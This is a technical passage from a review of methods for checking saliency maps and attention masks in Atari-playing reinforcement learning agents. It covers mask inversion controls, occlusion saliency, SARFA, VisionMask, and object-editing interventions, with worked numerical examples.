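Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common ways of altering a network's internal state push it outside the range that normal inputs produce. This is harmless when the difference doesn't affect later layers. The result is misleading when the altered state activates a pathway that normal inputs never use, because it then reflects that pathway and not the network's usual computation. Inverting a policy mask carries this risk because the dark cells may hold such unused pathways.

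Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) tested whether the misleading cases can be detected. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, inactive on every normal prompt in the benchmark, and made about 1.4 million interventions. An obvious check is to measure the distance from the altered state to the nearest natural one. On a pronoun-choice task, this check scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Interventions that worked through a planted pathway often produced states closer to natural ones than the other interventions did.

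A second check worked better. Liu and Chen limited each later unit to its range in normal runs with the same output, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The check scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual units out of range. It was unreliable when every unit stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, scoring 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models.

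The inversion test could borrow this idea. After inverting the mask, the tester would limit each masked feature to the range recorded during normal play. If the recorded maximum for agent B's feature is 1.5, the 9.0 becomes 1.5. If the score then recovers, that would suggest oversized features caused the collapse. If it stays low, that would be better evidence that the score collapsed because the agent lost the information in its bright cells, although unusual combinations of feature values could still be responsible.

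### Masks to compare with the inverted one

Inversion alone cannot tell these explanations apart, but several other masks can help, and all of them work on a trained agent:

- **A constant mask** gives every cell the current mask's average brightness. It keeps the overall strength of the signal and removes all information about location.
- **A shuffled mask** moves the current mask's values to random cells. It keeps the same numbers of bright and dark cells.
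- **A frame-swapped mask** comes from a frame in another episode. It keeps the typical layout of bright and dark areas but doesn't match the objects now on the screen.
- **Graded inversion** moves the mask part of the way, to M + λ(1 − 2M), with λ rising from 0 to 1.

The constant and shuffled masks have precedents in natural language processing. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) reports many cases in which the largest attention weight was high but shuffling the weights hardly changed the prediction. If the same happened in Atari, a bright spot on the policy mask would be weak evidence of why the agent chose its action.

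The controls are useful because different explanations predict different results. The full inversion can lower the score under any of these:

| What the policy branch needs from the mask | Constant | Shuffled | Frame-swapped | Graded inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A match with objects in the current frame | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls by λ = 0.5 |
| A fixed layout, such as a bright lower edge | Falls | Falls | Little change | Falls by λ = 0.5 |
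| Only the right overall brightness | Little change | Little change | Little change | Follows average brightness |
| Dark cells that stay shut | Falls | Falls | Falls if the dark area moves | Falls at small λ |

Graded inversion gives the most detail. At λ = 0.5 every cell is exactly 0.5, so the mask no longer distinguishes between locations. An agent that still plays well at this point doesn't need the mask. At λ = 0.05 a bright cell falls only from 0.90 to 0.86, but a dark one rises from 0.01 to 0.059, almost six times its normal value. If play collapses at this level, the dark cells are probably responsible, because the bright ones have barely changed.

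Mott and colleagues tested the opposite change by setting low attention weights to zero. This removed cells that were already dim, so the network received nothing at unusual strength. The same test on Mask-Attention A3C would show whether its dim cells matter. It is the best first test for a builder, because zeroing the dim cells would lower the score if they held large features.

Inverting a mask brightens its dark cells and dims its bright ones. Replacing M with the larger of M and 1 − M tests the first change alone, because it brightens the dark cells and leaves the bright ones unchanged. If the agent still plays well, dimming the bright cells must contribute to the drop in score under full inversion. If its score collapses, brightening the dark cells is enough to cause the damage, and the inversion result doesn't show whether dimming the bright cells also matters.

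The frame-swapped mask stays closest to normal conditions because both the mask and the features come from real play, but their combination may still be new to the network. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with natural states that fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal position of one state with the vertical position of another can give a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. Swapping masks between similar moments, such as two frames with the same number of invaders, should reduce the problem but also makes the test less demanding.

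Scores also exaggerate small effects, because mistakes carry over to later frames. If a control mask changes the chosen action in only 1% of frames, the chance of playing 100 frames without any change is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and in Breakout a single bad move can lose the ball. The tester should also apply each mask to recorded frames from normal play and measure how much π changes. This gives the immediate effect, before the agent reaches situations it never encountered in training.

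### Testing the value mask against returns

Itaya and colleagues inverted only the policy mask. Inverting the value mask could not change the score, because the agent doesn't use the critic during play. A test of the value mask has to measure the critic's output instead.

The natural standard is the return the agent actually goes on to receive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) made such a comparison for Atari agents that learn action values, setting their average estimates against the average discounted return from the states they visited. It found that one widely used method was consistently too optimistic. For a mask, averages are not enough, since a critic that gave every frame the same estimate could have the right average. The comparison has to go frame by frame:

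1. Play complete episodes with both masks normal. Save the value branch's features, the value mask and the reward at every frame.
2. Work backwards through each episode to compute the discounted return from every frame.
3. Recompute V(s) from the saved features with the normal, inverted and shuffled value masks, and with the other controls.
4. Compare each set of estimates with the same returns.

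The policy stays fixed throughout, so the game needs to run only once. This tests all the masks on the same frames and random events, which makes the comparison more precise than separate sets of games would.

Suppose the critic's grid in the invented game has three cells: one with the lamp, one with a decoration that doesn't affect the score, and one that is empty. Before masking, a lit lamp contributes 3.33 to the value and the decoration contributes 4. The value mask is 0.9 at the lamp and 0.1 elsewhere, and the bias is 2.56. In this example, the shuffle moves the 0.9 to the empty cell.

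| Frame | Average return | Normal mask | Shuffled mask | Inverted mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp lit, decoration | 5.76 | 5.96 | 3.29 | 6.49 |
| Lamp lit, no decoration | 5.76 | 5.56 | 2.89 | 2.89 |
| Lamp dark, decoration | 2.76 | 2.96 | 2.96 | 6.16 |
| Lamp dark, no decoration | 2.76 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| **Average error** | | **0.20** | **1.43** | **1.80** |

The inverted and shuffled masks both nearly hide the lamp, reducing its effect from 3 points to 0.33. The inverted mask also raises the decoration's effect from 0.4 to 3.6, which is why its error is larger than the shuffled mask's. Its average error is even larger than the 1.50 that would result from always guessing 4.26. The shuffled result is therefore a better measure here of what the critic loses when the mask no longer selects the lamp.

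Inverting a value mask can produce a large error even when the mask is uniform. A mask of 0.2 everywhere becomes 0.8, which quadruples every contribution to V, while shuffling it changes nothing. To separate errors caused by scale from those caused by lost information, the tester can fit a straight line from each mask's estimates to the returns in half of the episodes, then measure the remaining error in the other half.

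The returns must be computed with the same reward clipping and discount factor as the critic's training. Many Atari agents train on clipped rewards, where any gain above 1 counts as 1. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) applied the same clipping when it computed returns, because otherwise the estimates and the returns would be on different scales. If a recording stops before the game ends, the returns near the end are incomplete. With a discount factor of 0.99, leaving the last 460 frames out of the comparison keeps the weight of any missing reward below 1%.

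The value network will have some error even with the normal mask, so the useful measurement is how much the error grows when the mask changes. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) found that the value network of an agent trained on a simulated walking task was off by about 50% from the true values, even though it fitted its training targets well.

A single return also depends partly on luck. Sajed, Chung and White (2018), in *High-confidence error estimates for learned value functions*, describe the usual remedy of starting many times from the same state and averaging the returns. They note that earlier researchers chose the number of repetitions by intuition, from 10 to 5,000 per state, and they derive bounds on the resulting error. In an emulator, a tester can restart from the same state by restoring the ConvLSTM's memory along with the game.

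Squared error makes most of these repetitions unnecessary for comparing masks. If a state's true value is 5 and its returns have a variance of 9, an estimate of 5 has an expected squared error of 9, and an estimate of 3 has 4 + 9 = 13. The variance adds 9 to both, so the difference of 4 comes entirely from the estimates. But returns from neighbouring frames share most of their rewards, so the tester should calculate the uncertainty from differences between whole episodes and not treat each frame as independent.

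Sajed and colleagues recommend a percentage error with an upper limit. Using a percentage makes an error of 10 count for more when the true value is 1 than when it is 1,000. This measure suits their purpose of comparing reasonably accurate critics, but with a limit of 200%, a bad mask and a much worse one could receive the same result. A mask test should therefore also report the error without the limit.

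The tester should also record how far each altered mask moves V(s) from its normal estimate, because a critic can depend on a mask that doesn't make it more accurate. If shuffling changes the estimates a lot but not their error against the returns, the value map shows something the critic uses that doesn't improve its accuracy. This could happen with the background colours in Ninja on unfamiliar levels, where they no longer indicate how long a level will take.

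## Occluding the image to check each map

An occlusion test blurs or covers part of a frame and measures how much each output changes. Unlike inverting a mask, which changes signals inside the network, it changes only the input image. Each occluded frame produces both a new policy and a new state value, so the same frame can test both maps.

### Blurring one spot at a time

Greydanus and colleagues developed their version for A3C agents without masks. It makes a policy map and a value map of one frame in five steps:

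1. Run the agent normally up to frame I. Save its memory from the previous frame, its estimate V and its logits z, which are the action scores that enter the softmax.
2. Make a copy A of the whole frame with a Gaussian blur whose standard deviation is 3 pixels.
3. Pick a location (i,j) and mix the copy into the original around it. The weights G form a round spot centred on (i,j) with a standard deviation of 5 pixels.
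4. Run the agent on the mixed frame I′ from the saved memory, which gives z′ and V′.
5. Compute one score for each map, then move to the next location.

The formulas are

I′ = (1 − G) · I + G · A

policy saliency = ½ Σ (zₐ − z′ₐ)², summed over the actions a

value saliency = ½ (V − V′)²

If G peaks at 1, it is still 0.61 five pixels from the centre and 0.14 ten pixels away, so testing every pixel would add little. Greydanus and colleagues tested every fifth pixel in each direction. An 80 × 80 frame then has 16 × 16 = 256 locations, so the agent needs 256 forward passes in addition to the ordinary one. These passes produce both maps. An episode of 2,000 frames needs 512,000 extra passes, while a Mask-Attention A3C agent produces its masks without any.

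The method uses no gradients, so Itaya and colleagues are wrong to write that it computes its perturbed image from them and therefore needs back-propagation. Their mistake may come from a remark by Greydanus and colleagues that the difference between the two outputs approximates a gradient in the direction of the blur, but computing that difference takes only forward passes.

Because the blur leaves the agent's memory intact, an object can matter to the agent without showing up in the saliency map. In Pong, the map for a strong agent was bright on the agent's paddle and almost dark on the approaching ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned to exploit the game's predictable movements, but it may also have been following the ball from memory.

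They first tested memory by shrinking the LSTM's whole memory vector by 1%. The policies in Pong and Breakout changed most when this was done just before the ball reached the paddle, but the researchers note that any disturbance might matter most at that moment. A ConvLSTM allows a finer test because its memory is laid out in a grid, so a tester can shrink one cell at a time and draw a memory map for each output.

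### Hint pixels

Normally nobody can check whether a saliency map is right, because nobody knows which pixels the agent uses. Greydanus and colleagues therefore built agents for which they knew part of the answer. In three games, they added "hint pixels" whose brightness indicated a strong expert agent's preferred action to the top of every frame. One group of agents, which they call overfit, learned to predict the expert's action from these frames. A control group trained the same way but with random hints, so it had to use the game itself.

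After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the groups apart by watching them play. They could tell them apart by their saliency maps, which were bright on the hints for the overfit agents.

This is good evidence that the method can find a small, isolated cue that an agent relies on heavily. It is weaker evidence for cues spread over many objects, and no evidence about value maps, since these agents learned to copy actions. Someone building a two-mask agent could extend the test by adding a second group of hint pixels that encodes the expert's value estimate, and training the critic to reproduce that estimate. The policy mask should then highlight the action hints, and the value mask should highlight the value hints.

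The student survey showed videos of two of the Breakout agents, one from each group, and asked which was more robust. Adding saliency maps to the videos raised the number who picked the control agent from 11 of the 31 students (35.5%) to 18 (58.1%), and lowered the number who picked the overfit agent from 15 to 8. In both cases, five students could not tell.

The students also named the information each agent mainly used, and the maps helped them more with the overfit agent than with the control agent. With plain videos, 67.7% said the overfit agent used the ball. With the maps, the same percentage named the hint pixels. For the control agent, the share naming the ball fell from 41.9% with plain videos to 32.3% with the maps, probably because its map also highlighted the paddle and the bricks.

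Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only for the hint pixels. Maier and colleagues offer a larger test object, a copy of the Atari console that reproduces 64 games exactly and lets gradients pass through it. Researchers can check an explanation method against the console's known workings. But an agent that plays on this copy is still an ordinary neural network, so planted cues remain the more direct check on its maps.

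### Which change in the policy to measure

The policy formula has a weakness that the value formula lacks. It counts a uniform shift in the logits as a change, even though the probabilities stay the same. It also counts changes in the logits of actions that the agent was very unlikely to take.

Puri and colleagues designed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to avoid both problems. They wrote it for action values, but in an actor-critic agent the policy can take their place. For the chosen action, let Δp be the fall in its probability after the occlusion. Rescale the probabilities of the other actions to sum to 1, and let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these shares after and before. Then

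K = 1 / (1 + D)

SARFA saliency = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The score is high only if the chosen action becomes less likely and the balance among the other actions stays about the same.

Suppose the ship in the invented game can also wait, and its logits for right, left and wait are 2, 0 and 0:

| Effect of the occlusion | New logits | Squared-change score | New π(right) | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions lose 1 | 1, −1, −1 | 1.50 | 0.79 | 0 |
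| Left becomes as good as right | 2, 2, 0 | 2.00 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Right loses most of its lead | 0.57, 0, 0 | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

The original π(right) is 0.79, so the top-row occlusion does not change the agent's behaviour. The squared-change score still ranks it above the bottom-row occlusion, which makes the agent much less likely to steer right.

SARFA's treatment of the other actions is more debatable. In the middle row, the occlusion could have hidden a rock on the left. Puri and colleagues want such a feature to score lower because it mainly affects an action the agent did not take. But someone asking why the ship went right and not left would consider the rock the whole answer. For that question, Δp alone is the better measure, and it scores the last two rows alike.

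Puri and colleagues tested the maps on forty chess players, who solved 56.7% of puzzles without a map, 72.4% with SARFA's maps and 40.8% with maps made by the squared-change formulas. The squared-change maps often marked pieces irrelevant to the tactic. The result shows that SARFA's maps help people find a move. It is weaker evidence that they are accurate, because a map that correctly marked everything the chess program depended on could still distract players.

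Huber, Limmer and André (2021) make a more direct criticism in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and checked whether each method's maps changed. A map that changes little cannot depend much on what those layers learned. The maps of Greydanus and colleagues changed little when the output layer was randomized. Covering spots in black instead of blurring them made hardly any difference, but measuring the effect on only the chosen action made the maps far more sensitive to the output layer.

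When the actor and critic share their last hidden layer, their maps could look alike for that reason alone. Suppose occlusion changes this layer by Δh, and each of n actions has independent random weights wₐ with mean zero and variance σ². The average of Σ(wₐ · Δh)² is then nσ²‖Δh‖², which depends only on how far the hidden layer moved. With many actions, the sum stays fairly close to this average, so the map mostly shows which pixels disturb the hidden layer, regardless of how the output layer uses that change.

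### Covering regions in the order of each mask

Occlusion can also check a built-in mask without making a full saliency map. The tester covers the regions that the mask marks as bright and sees whether the right output moves:

1. Record a few hundred frames of normal play, with the agent's memory before each one.
2. Divide the frame into equal blocks, one for each cell of the mask.
3. Rank the blocks by the policy mask, by the value mask and at random.
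4. For each ranking, cover more and more blocks from the brightest down. Then start again with the original frame and work from the dimmest up.
5. At every step, record the fall in the probability of the original action and the change in V.

With ten steps in each direction, testing three rankings takes 60 passes per frame, less than a quarter of the compute needed for a saliency map. The crossed case, in which the tester covers what the value mask marks and measures the policy, needs no extra passes because every pass outputs both the policy and the value.

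Take the frame of the invented game with the rock on the left and the lamp lit, and only the actions left and right. The agent steers right with probability 0.88, and V is 5.76. The frame also contains a decoration and a patch of empty sky:

| Region | Policy mask | Value mask |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Decoration | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Lamp | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Sky | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Assume that a covered lamp looks dark and that a covered rock looks absent. The results are:

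| Covered because | Regions | Fall in π(right) | Change in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightest on policy mask | Rock | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Brightest on value mask | Lamp | 0 | 3.00 |
| Two brightest on policy mask | Rock, decoration | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Two brightest on value mask | Lamp, rock | 0.38 | 2.76 |
| Two dimmest on policy mask | Sky, lamp | 0 | 3.00 |
| Two dimmest on value mask | Sky, decoration | 0 | 0 |

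The two measurements have different units, so the useful comparison is within each column. Covering the top region on the policy mask changes the policy, but covering the top region on the value mask does not. Covering the top two regions on either mask lowers π(right) by the same amount, because the rock ranks second on the value mask and so is covered in both cases. A tester who covered only two regions at a time would wrongly conclude that the value mask explains the action equally well. Reporting results for each number of covered regions avoids this error.

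The table also shows that covering the decoration along with the rock has the same effect as covering the rock alone, even though the decoration is fairly bright on the policy mask. Hiding both the lamp and the rock changes V less than hiding only the lamp, because hiding the rock raises V by 0.24. Effects can cancel, so a small change after covering several regions does not prove that none of them matters.

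Covering the blocks cumulatively, starting with the dimmest, helps when the same information appears twice. If a game showed the oxygen level in two places, covering either one alone might change nothing. But if the outputs hold steady until only the brightest few blocks remain visible, those blocks are enough to produce the outputs.

Most objects in real frames matter to both outputs, so the crossed effects will rarely be zero, and both masks should beat the random ranking on both measurements. If the maps are specific, occluding the image in the order of a mask's own ranking should change that mask's output faster than using the other mask's ranking. If the two rankings change the policy equally fast, the policy mask adds nothing to what the value mask already shows about the choice of action.

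Covering part of the image also changes the masks, because the network computes them from the same frame. An object may therefore matter mainly because it affects how much weight a mask gives to other parts of the image. Repeating the test with both masks fixed at their original values shows how much of the effect comes from changes in the masks.

### Where attention and saliency disagree

*Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks* (George, 2021) made attention maps and blur saliency maps for several Atari agents and compared the two kinds of map by eye, without measuring how well they agreed.

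One agent followed the design of Mott and colleagues, in which the actor and critic share four attention maps. In the driving game Enduro, the brightest regions of these maps mostly stayed in the same place as the scene changed. The actor's saliency followed oncoming cars and the curve of the road, while the critic's fell mostly on the score. The attention maps sometimes covered the score and the agent's own car, but they did not show this difference between actor and critic.

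Agreement was better in an agent built on a vision transformer, a network that applies attention to small patches of the image. In Breakout, one of its attention maps stayed on the two upper corners of the brick wall, where the agent was trying to tunnel, and in Pong the attention often followed the ball. This agent's saliency maps were also most active as the ball approached the paddle. Another transformer agent, which attended to space and time together, seemed to look back a fixed number of frames whatever was happening, and George could not interpret its attention.

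A static attention map may still be correct. Attention weights control which places pass information on, while saliency measures whether changing the information there would change the output. An agent could keep its attention fixed on one patch of road and still react to every car that enters it, and its saliency would follow the cars. George also rescaled each attention map to run from 0 to 1 before drawing it, so a nearly even map would have looked as sharply divided as a selective one. The ranking test avoids that problem because rescaling does not change how the cells rank.

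### The choice of fill

When an occlusion replaces part of the image, the agent reacts to the replacement as well as to the loss. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) objects that such edits produce images the game could never draw, for which the network's output may have no clear meaning. Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur because a grey square adds its own edges and colours. But a blur that wipes out a small ball leaves the middle of a large block of one colour looking the same, so the map may be dark there even if the block matters a great deal.

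Huber and colleagues measured how much the fill matters. They used Q-learning agents on four Atari games, with 1,000 frames from each. Their insertion test starts from a fully covered frame and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, in the order given by the map. If the map is good, the agent's output recovers early and the area under the curve is large. They scored recovery of the advantage separately from recovery of the chosen action's value, which is the state value for an agent that always takes its best action. They also ran everything twice, with black and with random noise as the cover. These are the areas for Ms. Pac-Man, where higher is better:

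| Map | State value, black | State value, noise | Advantage, black | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Blurred spots | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

When parts of the image are covered with black, black squares give the best map for the state value and SARFA gives the best map for the advantage. When they are covered with noise, all three methods do worse than a random map on the state value. The colour of the squares largely explains this. When Huber and colleagues made the squares grey, the result under noise rose from 0.54 to 2.98 and the result under black fell to about the level of a random map, so the black and grey maps had each found the pixels that matter for one kind of damage.

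The split between value and advantage was more stable, though it did not always hold. With black covers, SARFA had the best advantage result in three of the four games. Black squares had the best state-value result in two games, and versions of LIME had the best in the other two. LIME covers irregular patches and fits a simple model to the agent's responses. Huber and colleagues also noticed that none of the SARFA maps they examined marked the score display, while maps from the other methods regularly did. This is consistent with the split, since the score shows how well the game is going but rarely makes one action better than another.

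For a two-mask agent, it is sensible to run the ranking test with at least two fills, one of them close to the game's background, and to trust only the differences that appear with every fill. The test also needs the random ranking for comparison. If covering random blocks changes the outputs as much as covering bright ones, the agent is probably reacting to the strangeness of the image.

*Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) avoids testing policies on unfamiliar images by training new ones that see only the pixels a mask leaves visible. Policies trained with the paper's own learned masks played well, while those trained with masks from gradients or from blurring earned clearly lower returns. But a new policy may use the visible pixels differently from the original agent, so its success shows only that the mask keeps enough information to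 play and doesn't establish that the original agent used that information.

### VisionMask

A newer approach trains a network to find the occlusion. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, introduced VisionMask, which takes a frame and outputs one mask per action for an agent that is already trained. The agent's weights stay fixed. For each mask m, VisionMask makes two pictures:

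kept = m · frame + (1 − m) · fill

removed = (1 − m) · frame + m · fill

During training, the kept picture for the chosen action should lead the agent to that action, and the kept pictures for other actions should not. The removed pictures should make all actions about equally likely. A penalty on the mask's area stops it from keeping everything.

Zuo and colleagues compared it with five other methods in six environments. Accuracy here is the share of frames in which the agent picks the same action from the kept picture as from the original. Deletion removes pixels from the most important down and records the probability of the original action, so lower is better. Insertion adds them back in the same order, so higher is better. For the PPO agents in two Atari games, the percentages were:

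| Method | Enduro: accuracy | Deletion | Insertion | Seaquest: accuracy | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred spots | 27.4 | 34.6 | 33.3 | 44.6 | 14.4 | 7.9 |
| SARFA | 27.9 | 33.3 | 33.4 | 44.8 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| VisionMask | 98.7 | 32.9 | 41.2 | 99.6 | 6.4 | 34.3 |

The large gap in accuracy overstates VisionMask's advantage. VisionMask trains on almost exactly this measure, while the other two methods produce scores that weren't designed for multiplying an image. A map that ranks the pixels correctly but gives them low values would leave the agent with a nearly blank image. Deletion and insertion depend only on the order of the pixels. On deletion in Enduro, the three methods are within two points of each other. VisionMask's lead on insertion is more convincing, particularly in Seaquest.

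The fill also affects these scores. In Super Mario Bros., VisionMask scored 67.5% on insertion when the fill was the game's background and 51.7% when it was black. That gap is nearly as large as VisionMask's lead over the next best method in the game, which scored 49.0%. On deletion, where lower scores are better, VisionMask scored 16.8% with black and 20.4% with the background.

Zuo and colleagues also showed maps to 63 people, and over 89% of the responses were that the maps helped them understand the agent. The participants gave opinions and did not have to predict anything, so the study can't show whether they understood the agent correctly. Any mask that a network learns in order to reproduce an action also carries a risk, because training may find a pattern of visible pixels that triggers the action but isn't the reason for it in the full frame.

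VisionMask explains only actions. A version for the critic could search for the smallest region that keeps V close to its original estimate. Training both versions on an already trained Mask-Attention A3C agent would give a second pair of maps to compare with the built-in masks. Agreement between the pairs would be stronger evidence than either pair alone, because they are calculated differently.

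### Recolouring objects during play

All of these measurements use single frames. Beylier and colleagues tested their maps over whole games of Breakout by changing the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents, whose maps had been brightest on the bricks, lost nearly all of their score at some stages of training. The A2C and PPO agents, whose maps gave the bricks much less weight, played as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents. Three other saliency methods, one of them based on occlusion, also showed that DQN and QR-DQN relied heavily on the bricks.

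The maps therefore predicted which agents would fail, which is stronger support for them than a good-looking heat map. However, the A2C and PPO maps came from a shared layer, so the attention they show on the bricks could belong largely to the critic. Recolouring the bricks might then have made the critic's estimates badly wrong without affecting the agent's play. Recording V during the same games and comparing it with the returns that followed would show whether the estimates went wrong.

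## Changing objects in the game to test an explanation

Recolouring the bricks changes how they look but leaves them in place. Itaya and colleagues made a larger change with their two-mask Seaquest agent by adding objects to the screen during play. They reasoned that an object highlighted by the agent's masks matters to its behaviour if altering the object changes that behaviour a lot.

### A fish and a full oxygen gauge

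In the first experiment, Itaya and colleagues waited until the agent had shot a fish and the fish had vanished, then drew it back into the image. In the second, they drew a full oxygen gauge on the screen before the submarine had refilled. Both objects appeared after frame 2:

| Frame | Masks after adding the fish | Action | Policy mask after adding the gauge | Value mask | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
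| 3 | Both bright on the fish | Moves right | Dark on the gauge | Not bright along the whole gauge | Rises |
| 4 | Both bright on the fish | Attacks the fish | Dark on the gauge | Not bright along the whole gauge | Rises |
| 5 and 6 | | | Dark on the gauge | Bright along the whole gauge | Descends |

Itaya and colleagues concluded that the fish and the oxygen level both greatly affect the agent's behaviour. They also concluded that the policy mask shows what matters for the action in the current state, while the value mask reflects the game over time.

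The submarine's movements don't fit this second conclusion. If the policy mask showed at once what the action depended on, the action should have changed with it in frame 3. Instead the submarine rose for two more frames and turned when the value mask changed. The value mask can't have caused the turn, because the critic plays no part in choosing actions. The fish experiment is also a problem. The value mask was bright on the fish in frame 3, as soon as the policy mask was, so whatever delayed its response to the gauge does not delay all its responses.

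The agent's memory could explain the whole sequence. Both branches use the same ConvLSTM, which mixes old information with new. Suppose one memory channel records how full the gauge is, and at each numbered frame it keeps 70% of its old content and takes 30% from the new image. When the gauge jumps from empty to full, the channel's value would be 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76 in frames 3 to 6. Suppose also that the policy mask darkens when this value exceeds 0.25, and that the value mask spreads and the submarine turns when it exceeds 0.6. This would reproduce the published sequence. The difference in timing would then come from the thresholds, which could just as easily have been reversed.

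An agent playing Seaquest has a reason to remember the oxygen bar. *Graying the black box* (2016), a study of agents that learn action values, found that a flickering oxygen bar marks the low-oxygen states. If the bar is missing from some frames, the agent can't rely on a single frame to tell how much oxygen is left and has to combine several. It may then need several frames to register that the bar is full.

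Another, simpler explanation is that the game itself may have refilled the oxygen. Drawing a gauge does not change the oxygen in the game, but a refill is possible if the submarine reached the surface, and Itaya and colleagues write that it "rose to sea level" in frames 3 and 4. After any refill, one would expect the value mask to lie along the whole gauge and the submarine to descend, so frames 5 and 6 might have looked the same without the drawn gauge. Replaying the game from frame 2 without the drawn gauge would have tested this, but Itaya and colleagues report no such comparison.

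The fish experiment also needs a comparison, because the fish reappeared just after the agent had shot it and the agent might have fired again anyway. Each experiment has only one published sequence, so readers can't tell how often the agent responds this way.

### From a heat map to a claim that can fail

Atrey and colleagues examined how researchers had used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents. In a pool of 90 papers, they found 46 claims based on saliency maps, spread across 11 papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

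Two of those three came from a study that changed the image. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers added a pellet beside a route the agent had followed in training, and the agent went past it without eating it. In Space Invaders, they inverted a triangular formation of invaders, and the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear them. Both results suggested that the agent had memorised a routine.

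The third concerned oxygen in Seaquest. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) describes a method that generates images for which an agent rates a given action highly. Many of the images showed low oxygen whichever action the researchers chose, although going up is the only sensible action when oxygen is low. They inferred that the agent had not learned the importance of surfacing, then watched it play and found that it died mainly from suffocation.

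Nine of the 46 claims relied on attention maps, and none had been tested. One was that a Seaquest agent's attention gathers around the oxygen bar as oxygen runs low, and that the submarine rises in response. Itaya and colleagues later made almost the same claim about their policy mask.

Atrey and colleagues objected that many claims could not be proved wrong. Their example, taken from *Graying the black box*, is that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. They proposed a standard form instead:

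{objects X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

Each part of the explanation can then be wrong independently of the others. The objects may not be salient in other frames, the agent may be using something that only appears alongside them, or the behaviour may not follow.

They also sorted interventions by what they change:

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept being tested | Example |
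|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changed | Same | Same | Adding noise too faint for people to notice |
| Semantics-preserving | Changed | Changed | Same | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Changed | Changed | Changed by accident | Moving the player to another place |

The drawn fish and gauge fit none of these rows. They change the pixels and what the scene appears to mean, but they don't affect the game itself. An agent cannot score by shooting at the drawn fish, and it may suffocate if it relies on the drawn gauge. The agent's first response can still be informative, but later frames become harder to interpret as the picture and the game diverge.

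### Tunnels, scores and enemies

Atrey and colleagues tested three claims of their own on actor-critic agents without masks. They used ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games whose internal state a tester can edit, and made three kinds of saliency map, based on blurring, covering whole objects, and gradients.

The first claim was that a Breakout agent recognises a tunnel in the bricks and aims at it. If so, moving the bricks sideways should move the bright spot with the tunnel. But the tunnel became less salient when the bricks moved left and more salient when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well didn't restore the original pattern. This is good evidence that the maps don't show a general response to tunnels. It is weaker evidence about aiming, because the test measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball.

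The second claim concerned Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player. Atrey and colleagues suggested that the agent used the score as a guide to its route, and altered the display in four ways while the agent played. The correlations below compare changes in reward with changes in the score's saliency, using the maps made by covering objects:

| Change to the displayed score | Correlation | p-value |
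|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Fixed at one number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | 0.20 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 each step | 0.119 | 0.00015 |

The paper's main text states that only one of these correlations is significant, but three are significant by the p-values in its appendix. All three are still weak, since even a correlation of 0.274 accounts for only 7.5% of the variation. Part of the relationship may also be artificial, because when an agent died early, Atrey and colleagues set the saliency to zero and held the reward constant for the remaining steps, which changes both measurements at once.

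All four alterations changed how much reward the agent collected, although the score remained about as salient as before. The map therefore correctly showed that the score display mattered, but it could not show how the agent used the display or which changes to it would reduce its reward the most.

The third claim was that the Amidar agent avoids enemies because it notices when they are nearby. Atrey and colleagues compared each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player over 1,000 frames, then moved enemies closer or further away. After the moves, the correlations in the object-covering maps ranged from −0.063 to 0.039, and none was significant.

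The results for the blur-based maps are less clear-cut than their summary, which reports no correlation. In ordinary play, all five enemies were more salient when they were closer, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. After the moves, only the enemy with the most data still showed a significant relationship (−0.126, p = 0.01). An enemy's closeness may therefore have a small effect on these maps that the other four samples were too small to detect. These correlations don't measure whether the agent avoids enemies, so that part of the claim remains untested.

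### Does the criticism apply to built-in masks?

Atrey and colleagues included attention maps in their survey but not in their experiments. Their objection that saliency maps rely on unnatural images does not apply to a mask, which the network computes from an ordinary frame. The network also uses the policy mask to choose its action, as inverting the mask during play confirms, whereas deleting a saliency map would not affect the action.

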